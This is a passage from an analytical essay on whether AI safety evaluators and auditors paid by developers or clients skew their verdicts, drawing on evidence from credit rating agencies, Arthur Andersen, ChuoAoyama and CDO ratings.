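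Drivers wanted a certificate and gained little personally from cleaner exhaust, while the dental patient wanted healthy teeth and had no reason to prefer a dentist who overlooked decay. AI assurance firms have both kinds of client. A developer that needs an outside assessment before a launch is like the driver, and its assessor has reason to be lenient even if the assessor also sells repairs. A bank that fears its new customer-service agent will leak account details is more like the patient, and is more likely to be told that its risk is greater than it is. Overstatement should therefore be most common where the client wants protection, can't judge how much it needs, and has no deadline that bad news would threaten.

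### Striking findings as advertising

A red-teamer can profit from an alarming result without selling any repair. A firm that breaks the safeguards of a famous model can publish the attack and attract press and new clients. It would get much less attention for reporting that a month of attempts had failed. Red-teamers therefore have a reason to publicise their most dramatic results, which pushes published estimates of risk up, while developers who shop for the mildest evaluator push them down. In the earlier example of a model with a true risk of 50, the lowest of three honest measurements averaged 41.5, and the highest would average 58.5. If red-teamers publicise the highest and developers the lowest, both numbers will mislead the public even though the tests were unbiased.

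An accurate finding can also sound more general than it is. Suppose a red-teamer gets instructions for a cyberattack out of a model once in 1,000 attempts. A headline saying that attackers "can" get the model to help them would be true, but it would also be true if half the attempts had worked. Whether one success in 1,000 matters depends on how easily an attacker could keep trying and how much harm one success would do. A report that gives the number of attempts lets readers judge this.

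Safety testers have a legitimate reason to publicise their worst result, because attackers need only one method that works. An average over many failed attacks could make a model with one severe flaw look safe. So a preference for dramatic findings distorts estimates of how often safeguards fail much more than it distorts conclusions about whether they can fail.

### Blame for misses

Evaluators may also overstate risk to protect themselves. If an evaluator passes a model that later helps someone carry out an attack, journalists and legislators will want to know how the evaluator missed the danger. But if the evaluator raises a false alarm, the developer adds a safeguard, no attack happens, and no one can easily show that the safeguard was unnecessary.

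The effect of this imbalance on a verdict is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the chance, on the evaluator's own evidence, that a danger is real. If a miss would cost the evaluator *M* and a false alarm *A*, the evaluator does best for itself by raising the alarm when

*r* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

In an invented example, an evaluator loses $10 million if it misses a danger and $500,000 if it raises a false alarm, so it is better off warning of any danger with a chance above about 5%. If an undetected danger costs society $100 million and a needless delay costs it $25 million, society is better off with a warning only when the chance is above 20%. The evaluator would then warn about a danger with a 10% chance, even though society would be better off accepting it.

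For a catastrophe, by contrast, an evaluator with a 5% threshold warns too rarely. If the undetected danger would cost society $1 billion, an alarm is worth raising at a chance of about 2.4%. A low threshold for warnings therefore doesn't prove that an evaluator overstates risk. An evaluator that reports a 5% chance and recommends delay may be giving accurate information and good advice. It overstates the risk if it reports that 5% chance as 50% to make sure the developer listens.

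How much blame evaluators face for missing a risk is uncertain and surely varies. A government institute or a well-known charity has a public reputation to protect, while a contractor whose report stays confidential may never have to answer for a miss. Evaluators that depend on developers' repeat business also risk losing it if they raise false alarms. Fear of blame is therefore more likely to make evaluators overstate risk if they answer to the public than if they answer to developers.

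### The charge that alarm is a business

These suspicions became a political argument in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a widely read warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how critics soon replied that the two companies profit from public fear, because it excites investors and leads to regulation so expensive that smaller rivals can't compete. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the episode a "psy op (for lack of a better term)". Parker Thayer, a researcher, described it as the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation", and pointed out that some large donors to AI safety work also hold shares in Anthropic.

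*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, extends the charge to evaluators. The foundation, an American group that campaigns against what it regards as internet censorship, argues that AI safety "operates as a reinforcing system" in which developers commission evaluations, safety groups "produce and interpret alarming incidents", charities subsidise journalists who cover the risks, and the resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators more power. It complains that "the people defining the danger are proposed as its official referees". The foundation singles out METR, which it calls Anthropic's favoured evaluator, for its chief executive's political opinions and its work with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government. Those opinions and ties might explain a bias, but they are irrelevant to whether METR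 measured a particular model correctly.

The White House took up parts of the argument. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" are "a HOAX". The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its supporters work on or donate to AI safety. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official said that if companies thought the situation so dire, "they have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

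The official's point is a fair test of sincerity, but a company that believes in the danger could still fail it. A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, so it might refuse to go first.

According to Curi, some officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. For instance, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR answers that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Critics who cite such ties need to say which direction of bias they expect. Loyalty to a movement that fears AI would lead an evaluator to overstate the risk, but friendship with a developer's leaders would more naturally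 lead it to understate the risk, unless developers want people to be alarmed.

### Two replies

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, denies that people who sell safety work overstate risk. He points first to people with nothing to gain from doing so. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. Several prominent critics gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

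Alexander's second argument is that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, can hardly have invented his fears about AI to protect a company he would found years later. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about whether competing organisations could cooperate on safety.

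This is strong evidence against the claim that company leaders made the danger up. It is weaker evidence against a subtler version of the charge, in which everyone is sincere but who gets heard depends on money. A donor who worries about AI will tend to fund evaluators who share the worry, and those evaluators will have more staff, reports and press coverage than equally sincere colleagues who worry less. The survey helps somewhat here because most of its respondents did not work for developers, but its questions were about the long-term future of humanity, so it can't show whether a particular evaluator exaggerated the risk of a particular model.

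Tyler Johnston, replying in the newsletter Model Republic, argues that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He collected over 10,000 Twitter posts, identified dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including one on METR. All nine surged right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, political groups that oppose regulation, or the AI industry, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype. Johnston concedes that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too.

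Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing this argument, so he can't estimate from his sample how many people believe it for reasons of their own. A critic's financial interest also doesn't make the criticism false. But Johnston does show that both camps have backers who would profit from winning, so a reader who dismisses every interested party will be left with almost no sources.

### How far to discount an interested warning

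A better response is to give an interested party's warning less weight. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and then an evaluator reports one. If the evaluator detects 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models, the reader should put the chance at 69%. If the evaluator sells the remedy and still detects 90% of real flaws but wrongly flags 60% of sound models, the same report should raise the reader's estimate only to 27%.

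Even an evaluator that raised the alarm about every model would leave the reader's estimate at 20%, where it started, because its warnings wouldn't be evidence of either danger or safety. People who reject a warning because somebody profits from it often mistake a reason to ignore the warning for a reason to think the model is safe.

Some claims that serve the speaker's financial interest don't need to be discounted, because anyone can check them. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen may gain business if clients agree, but a sceptic can read the evaluations and count how many leave this out.

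When the evidence is private, the client can pay for a second opinion. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated when this would be worthwhile for a dental patient, assuming that the second dentist was as likely as the first to recommend a needless filling. If another examination cost 93 francs and the treatment cost 535, a second opinion was worthwhile for any patient who had originally put the chance of needing a filling below 47%. By the same formula, and with the same rate of needless recommendations, a company facing a $2 million safety programme should pay $200,000 for a second assessment if it had originally put the chance of needing the programme below about 63%. A second assessor that has agreed not to bid for the work would be even better.

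## The case that reputation and professional standards keep paid assessors honest

Companies have paid outside accountants to check their books since the nineteenth century, and few people in the assurance professions think this is improper. The professions' view is that a client can safely choose and pay its assessor if the assessor works to professional standards and would lose a great deal by breaking them. In principle, the threat of that loss should also discourage assessors from exaggerating risk, but nearly all the evidence comes from auditors who were too lenient.

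### The profession's response to the accord

In November 2026, two firms that sell AI audits, Schellman and A-LIGN, responded publicly to the White House accord. Desai, who runs Schellman, doesn't object to developers hiring their own auditors, but wants those auditors to follow the kind of standards that financial reporting and cybersecurity already have. Desai says assessors should disclose commercial ties before they start, test against defined criteria, explain their methods and let independent reviewers check the quality of their work. The A-LIGN executive writes in Federal News Network that a credible audit market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

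Patrick Sullivan, A-LIGN's vice-president of strategy, concedes in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial. His solution is accreditation, in which another body checks that the audit firms follow the rules. Accreditors usually charge the firms they check, so they can have the same conflict of interest, although an accreditor with hundreds of paying firms depends little on any one of them.

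Schellman and A-LIGN would both gain from rules that favour established audit firms, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Their point about undercutting is a problem for anyone who relies on reputation alone. If buyers could tell careful audits from careless ones, and wanted the careful ones, good auditors could charge more and would need no protection.

Professional duty is meant to keep assessors honest even when honesty is unprofitable. In *Public Company Auditing*, a board member of the PCAOB, the American regulator that inspects company audits, calls auditing a "profession of courage" because auditors must often tell the truth against their instinct for self-preservation. Reputation is supposed to make honesty profitable, so that telling the truth takes less courage.

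### Four premises

The reputation argument assumes that errors come to light and that people attribute them to the assessor rather than to bad luck or a deceitful client. It also assumes that relying parties can switch to other assessors' reports, which gives clients a reason to leave too, and that the future income an assessor could lose is worth more than what it gains from one lenient report.

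Let *d* be the chance that an error comes to light, *a* the chance that people then blame the assessor, *s* the share of its business that leaves, *L* the value of all its future business, and *G* the expected gain from leniency. An assessor that cares only about money stays honest when

*d* × *a* × *s* × *L* > *G*

This breaks the earlier *qC*, the expected cost of exposure, into four parts. Suppose the assessor expects $200 million of future profit, errors surface 20% of the time, people blame the assessor for half of those, and a quarter of its business then leaves. Leniency would cost it $5 million on average, far more than the $1.2 million it was worth in the earlier example. But if errors surface only 4% of the time, the expected cost falls to $1 million and leniency becomes profitable. Leniency is also profitable for a small firm with $20 million of future profit, whose expected cost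 is $500,000 even at the higher rate of discovery. Because the four terms multiply, a low value for any one of them can make leniency profitable even when the other three are high.

Some economists think the premises hold well enough in practice. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley model credit ratings and find that reputation keeps them sound even though debt issuers pay for them. Some distortion remains in their model because issuers can keep a rating secret, as AI developers usually can with an assessment.

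### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron hid debts in off-the-books partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002 because its staff had shredded documents about the audit, and a jury convicted the firm in June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but little of the firm remained by then.

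Andersen's collapse is the standard example of what an auditor can lose. Enron's audit and consulting fees made up only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, and no sensible firm would knowingly risk the rest to keep that client. Yet Andersen approved Enron's accounts, so the case is also evidence against the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest.

One likely reason is that the people who deal with a client bear only part of the harm from a scandal. All of Andersen's partners shared its reputation, but those who worked on Enron depended on that client far more than the firm did. The same could happen at a large accounting firm that audits an AI developer, because a client that is tiny for the firm might still be the most important one in a partner's career.

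Andersen had also survived several earlier failures. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, list its audits of Waste Management, Sunbeam and the Baptist Foundation of Arizona, over which it settled claims for $27 million, $110 million and $217 million respectively. It had begun to lose some clients before Enron's problems emerged. But according to Skinner and Srinivasan's review of Barton's work, 95% of the clients that left in the post-Enron period Barton studied did so after Andersen was indicted. By then a client might have left because it doubted that Andersen would survive, whatever it thought of the firm's audits.

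### The clients that left ChuoAoyama

Japan offers a cleaner test because investors there hardly ever sued auditors, so a scandal threatened little except an auditor's reputation and its standing with the regulator. In 2005 the cosmetics company Kanebo revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Its auditor was ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms and a member of the international network PwC. Three ChuoAoyama auditors later pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. In May 2006 the regulator ordered the firm to suspend its audits for two months.

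Skinner and Srinivasan counted the firm's listed clients each year. The total fell from 469 to 362 after the suspension, a loss of 23%. The 362 include 52 clients of a smaller firm that PwC had set up as a better-quality alternative. Large companies and those with good growth prospects were the most likely to leave, as one would expect if they needed investors to trust their accounts. The companies that left that summer didn't follow their old audit partners to new firms, which makes it more likely that they were worried about quality.

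PwC's behaviour is further evidence that reputation matters. It sent senior staff from Britain and the United States to fix the Japanese firm, and when irregularities emerged at another client, Nikko Cordial, it announced that the firm would close. PwC gave up a large part of its Japanese business to protect its name elsewhere.

ChuoAoyama's loss of 107 clients probably reflects both reputation and regulation, because clients left in large numbers only after the regulator acted. Kanebo disclosed the fraud in 2004, and prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices in 2005, yet the firm had 471 clients one year and 469 the next. Earlier frauds at a retailer, a securities firm and a bank had also implicated it. The suspension itself made leaving easier, because many clients had to look for a temporary auditor anyway. Skinner and Srinivasan describe most earlier evidence on reputation as mixed at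 best. Lennox, for example, found that British companies generally kept their auditors after audit failures between 1987 and 1994.

The Japanese case also shows how relying parties such as investors can punish an auditor they don't employ, by paying less for its clients' shares. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that news of ChuoAoyama's poor audits lowered the share prices of its clients and, to a lesser extent, those of other large auditors' clients. A lower share price gives a company a reason to find a more trusted auditor. But the effect on other auditors' clients suggests that auditors partly share a reputation, and that a careless firm therefore doesn't bear all the harm from its own scandal.

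Clients also need another auditor to switch to. The regulator doubted that every ChuoAoyama client could find a temporary one. *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* (Murase, Numata and Takeda) found that clients more concerned about their reputation tended to leave the firm's successor, but that sensitivity to reputation declined after the successor collapsed. Punishing one large auditor may make it harder to punish the next, because clients have fewer alternatives left.

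### When a good name is worth spending

A good reputation can tempt an assessor to be lenient. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a credit rating agency that repeatedly rates complex products. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from other work. If rating complex products is its main source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it inflates its ratings every time once its reputation is good enough.

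In this model, one more honest rating adds little to an already excellent reputation, but that reputation makes a lenient rating more valuable to the client. An agency might therefore spend years earning trust and then exploit it by giving lenient ratings. As support, Mathis and colleagues point out that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating rose over the eight years before they wrote. The rise fits the model but could have other causes, including changes in how banks designed the securities.

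If the model carries over to AI, a firm such as A-LIGN seems less likely than a specialist to skew its findings for one client. A-LIGN advertises more than 5,700 clients, so a frontier developer would have to pay a very large fee to make up for the trust the firm would lose among the others. A specialist that depends on fees from two or three frontier developers doesn't have this protection.

Hunt, in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, doubts that a rating agency's reputation for other work does much to keep it honest when it rates a new kind of product. The agency has no reputation to lose for rating something it has never rated before. Its mistakes may not hurt its older business either, if investors regard the new product as a separate and harder problem. Customers might likewise forgive an accounting firm for misjudging an AI model and go on trusting its financial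 audits. Hunt proposes making agencies give up the profits from poor ratings of new products, unless they disclosed the low quality at the time. Someone would have to establish afterwards that the rating was poor, which is hard when the rating concerns a rare disaster.

### Which premises hold for AI

An accountant's mistake has a fair chance of surfacing eventually, because a company that invents profits tends to run short of cash, but an AI evaluator can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Suppose an evaluator reports that each of 20 models has a 1% chance of causing a severe incident before its developer retires it, but the evidence supports 3%. If the true risk is 3% and the models' risks are independent, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 causes an incident. Even an incident would be limited evidence that the evaluator was wrong, since there would be an 18% chance of at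 least one if the true risk were 1%. A reader who initially thought 1% and 3% equally likely should raise the probability of 3% to only about 71% after seeing at least one incident.

If an evaluator calls a model's safeguards strong and hobbyists get past them within days, everyone can see the mistake. Reputation should therefore do much more to keep evaluators honest about common failures, such as everyday misuse or data leaks, than about catastrophe, where the people relying on their assessments most need accuracy.

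Inspection can expose poor work before it causes a disaster. The PCAOB, which Congress created after Enron, inspects audits of American listed companies, but AI has no equivalent. Even the PCAOB depends on political support, and the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, though the Senate removed the proposal. The largest firms' inspection results have since looked so good that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the audits have improved or the regulator has weakened. Outsiders can only guess, because the PCAOB's internal processes are confidential.

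It is also hard to blame an AI evaluator for an error. An accountant works to published rules, so investigators can compare the audit with those rules. But Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she and the client decide together what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". If harm follows, the evaluator can say it tested what it and the client had agreed on. Courts and legislators have not settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and then hurts someone.

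The joint certificate from the AICPA and AIUC should help keep assessors honest by giving them common criteria. Its sponsors call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. But a business can control its own risks while its model remains dangerous to people outside the business.

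Relying parties have few alternatives and little idea which are better. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". A large company that wants an evaluation calls one of a handful of familiar firms, which may be familiar for reasons other than accuracy. The reputation that audit firms advertise is also mostly with the companies they audit. A-LIGN, for instance, reports 96% customer satisfaction, but a customer can be satisfied because the audit was rigorous or because it was quick and painless, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

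Scarcity does help honest evaluators in one way, because the threat of losing a client is weaker when the developer can't easily replace a strict evaluator. Suppose the chance that an accurate report loses the $4 million client falls from 30% to 10%. The expected gain from leniency then falls from $1.2 million to $400,000, and honesty becomes more profitable even for the small firm that stood to lose $500,000. But this works only if developers have to hire someone competent. The Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the state's law describes "a profession that does not exist". The accord sets no qualifications, so a developer unhappy with a specialist could hire a firm that has never tested a frontier model.

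The premise most likely to hold in AI is that a firm's future income is valuable. Demand for assurance is growing, so a firm with a good name today could earn much more from it in ten years. Owners who plan to sell the firm within a few years may care less about that later income. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) reports a similar warning about accounting from George Botic, the PCAOB's acting chair. Botic said that private equity investors' interest in short-term returns could eventually lead firms to put profit ahead of audit quality, and that mergers could leave fewer firms to choose from.

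### What the client's fee buys

Client payment helps an assessor get the confidential material it needs, such as incident logs, security plans and unreleased models, which most outsiders have no legal right to see. A developer will share more with a firm that it has vetted and that has signed a contract to keep its secrets. But the access depends on the developer's consent, which it can give without paying. Anthropic, for example, let METR attack its internal monitoring systems, though METR takes no money from frontier developers.

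The fee matters more for the supply of trained people. A-LIGN says it employs over 400 auditors and has completed more than 31,000 audits, and its clients' fees paid for that experience. Non-profit evaluators such as METR are tiny by comparison. To replace client-paid auditors, a government would have to find the budget and compete with developers and audit firms for staff, and it could hardly do so before the accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

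Most of those 400 auditors probably know far more about checking access controls than about testing whether a model can help build a weapon. Desai acknowledges that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Fees from ordinary companies have produced a large workforce that can audit controls, but developers would have to pay for a lot of new training before the same firms could also test what models can do.

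## Whether the payer changes the verdict: credit ratings and pollution audits

To test whether payment skews an assessment, researchers need to compare assessors who examine the same thing in the same way but are paid by different parties. Bond ratings in the early 1970s happened to allow this comparison, because two agencies graded the same bonds while one charged borrowers and the other charged investors. In 2009, four economists set up such a comparison in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

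### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

A company can borrow from many investors at once by selling bonds, which are promises to repay a loan with interest. A credit rating agency judges how likely the company is to repay, and how much investors would recover if it didn't. The agency gives the bond a grade, from AAA for the safest down to D for default. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and investors call anything lower junk. A better grade lets the company borrow more cheaply. It also gives the company more potential lenders, because some pension funds aren't allowed to buy junk bonds and insurers must hold more capital against them.

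Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but subscribers could pass them on to people who hadn't paid. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that agencies began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, at about the time that cheap photocopying spread. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. By 2008 S&P was charging companies at least $67,500 for a rating, and for most bonds up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond. Investors who rely on the ratings now read them for free, so they have no direct say in which agency is hired.

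### Standard & Poor's before and after 1974

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. It used Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark for S&P's, which removes the effect of anything that changed both agencies' ratings, such as a recession. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared.

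The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this reduced a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that would bring it higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and therefore more to gain from a better rating.

This is good evidence that the payer changed the verdict, but it doesn't show which verdict was right. S&P may have been too generous after 1974, or too harsh before then, when its customers were investors who stood to lose money on a bad bond.

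Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switches and reached a conclusion more favorable to issuer-pay. An agency that works for the issuer can see plans and budgets that the public can't, so its higher ratings might reflect better information. Bonsall found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies later earned higher profits. Issuer-paid agencies' default predictions also became more accurate and timely after the switch, relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Where the two kinds of agency disagreed, bond dealers quoted narrower gaps between their buying and selling prices, which suggests that the market had more information.

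Ratings can become more generous and more informative at the same time. Suppose one agency sees only published accounts and rates two companies BBB. Another agency, which has seen both companies' confidential plans, rates one A and the other BBB. The second agency's ratings are higher on average, but they also give investors more information if the A is deserved.

Both papers could therefore be right. Better information would explain why S&P's ratings of weaker borrowers rose, because those borrowers have the most to explain to an agency. It less obviously explains why confidential information should favour the clients who pay the highest fees, unless they also share more of it. And since the information comes from the client, the agency is likely to hear good news sooner than bad. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a developer gives them closer access to its models and staff, because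 the extra information comes from people with an interest in the evaluators' conclusions.

### Mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis

Ratings went wrong on a much larger scale in the market for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many loans or bonds, often linked to mortgages, and sells investors claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if much of the pool is risky. A larger AAA tranche lets the issuer sell more of the pool as very safe.

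*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examines 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big rating agencies. It compares the share of each CDO that qualified as AAA under the agency's own model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The agency rated a larger share AAA than its model supported in 84% of cases, and on average it added about 12 percentage points. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst under the model, the average AAA share was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% in the agency's ratings.

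The obvious good reasons for an agency to overrule its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, didn't explain these adjustments, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments suffered more downgrades later. The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs that closed before April 2007 met its stated limit on the chance of default for that grade, and over 90% met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang calculate that if the agency had followed its model and its limits, the average AAA tranche would have received a BBB rating.

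The banks that put CDOs together had a lot of influence over the rating agencies. The banks had free access to the rating software, so they often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. If a bank couldn't agree with an agency's analysts, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. One agency analyst complained in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

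Issuers paid for all these ratings, so the study can't show that ratings paid for by investors would have been better. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* comes closer to isolating the client's influence. It compares two teams inside one agency that used the same model. The ratings team dealt with clients and had to bring in business, while the surveillance team monitored CDOs after their sale. The comparison covers 355 CDOs on which the surveillance team had reported within 180 days of the first rating.

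The surveillance team was more pessimistic than the ratings team. It assumed defaults were about 15% more correlated, meaning more likely to come in clusters. In 37% of cases it rated the underlying assets at least one grade worse than the ratings team had, and in only 10% at least one grade better. Overall, its estimates of risk were about 5% higher. It was also more accurate, because the CDOs whose correlation it had raised most were the most likely to lose their AAA ratings later.

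The surveillance team worked later, so it could have known things that the ratings team didn't. But the teams also disagreed about pools that were complete when the ratings team examined them, and about CDOs from before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. Both teams worked for the same company and were funded by the same issuers' fees, so the most likely explanation is that dealing with clients made the ratings team more lenient. That fits the laboratory experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which advisers' estimates depended on whom they worked for but not measurably on how they were paid. However, having a second team didn't help investors much. Griffin and Tang's test found that about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer deserved its rating, based on the surveillance team's figures, and the agency doesn't seem to have acted on this.

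### Downgrades that cost the client money

The agencies have argued that the problem was confined to CDOs and similar products, which were unusually complicated. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, looked for it in a simpler market, corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a 2005 loan to Walt Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have added 0.01 percentage points to the interest rate, or up to $225,000 a year. An agency that ignored its clients' interests would be as willing to make a downgrade that raised the client's interest rate as one that didn't.

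Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies were more reluctant to make downgrades that would be costly to the borrower. When the cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, which is 26% of the average rate. The effect was stronger for the agencies' potentially most profitable clients. Borrowers shopping for a lenient agency can't easily explain this, because the comparison follows the same borrower and the same agency over time. The effect also held when commodity prices collapsed and some borrowers were visibly in trouble, so companies hiding bad news from the agencies can't be the whole explanation.

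The banks that made these loans seem to have expected leniency, because they charged higher interest margins when a downgrade would be expensive. They were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them faster. The investors who bought them, such as mutual funds, demanded much less extra interest for the same risk. If AI evaluations have a similar bias, large customers with their own experts may learn to allow for it, while smaller customers and the public trust the reports as written.

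### Competition from a third agency

Moody's and S&P dominated corporate ratings until Fitch, a much smaller agency, began expanding through mergers in 1997. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could examine how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as competition increased.

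The older agencies' ratings became more generous and less useful. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. The ratings of both older agencies also corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded.

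Shopping is again an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less reason to protect that reputation. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) offers another explanation, using a model in which competition drives down fees and agencies then put less effort into each rating.

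Fitch didn't enter industries at random, which leaves room for other explanations. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Competition can help in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which insurers' ratings improved when S&P began to compete with the established agency. They also cite a study that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, who get their income indirectly from investors and find out sooner than rating agencies whether they were right.

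AI evaluators resemble rating agencies more than stock analysts in both respects. More evaluators would ease the shortage of qualified people, but if they compete for developers' fees, there is no good reason to expect stricter reports.

### When investors pay

Some evidence supports charging investors, rather than the rated companies, for credit ratings. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite research which found that Moody's was slower to reflect bad news than Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by investors' subscriptions. In their model, an agency makes larger errors when the company orders the rating than when investors do. However, investors in the model order ratings too often, and the cost of the unnecessary ones can cancel the benefit of greater accuracy.

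Investors don't always want accuracy, either. American insurers must hold $0.40 of capital for every $100 they invest in the safest category of corporate bonds, and $4.60 for every $100 in the best category of junk. So an insurer benefits from a bond that counts as safe but pays the high interest of a risky one. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) tested whether Egan-Jones, a rating agency that charges investors, gave its customers what they wanted.

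Fazeli examined ratings from 2013 to 2015, focusing on newly issued bonds. After allowing for differences in the bonds and in the companies' finances, Fazeli found that among bonds in the same regulatory category, those paying the most interest were the most likely to get a better rating from Egan-Jones. Normally one would expect the opposite, because investors demand more interest when they see more risk. Moody's ratings did not show this pattern, even though issuers paid for them.

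The study covers one agency over two years, and Egan-Jones may simply have disagreed with the market about some bonds. But other research also gives little reason to assume that investor-paid ratings are better. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and either similarly accurate or less accurate. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so the difference between those two must come from something other than who pays.

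Whether changing who pays helps therefore depends on why the new payer wants the verdict. An insurer that covers an AI system's mistakes needs to know how common they are. But a hospital that must show its regulator a certificate before it can use the system may be content with a lenient assessment, even if it chooses and pays the evaluator itself.

### Liability and false warnings

In July 2010 the US Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act, which increased rating agencies' liability for their ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law. They found no evidence that it made ratings more accurate. After it passed, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings (junk ratings for companies that then didn't default).

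According to Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), the study, which used data from 2006 to 2012, found that agencies rated bonds as junk 20% more often after the law and gave nearly twice as many false warnings. When an agency downgraded a company, the company's stock and bond prices fell only about half as much as before, presumably because investors learned less from the downgrade.

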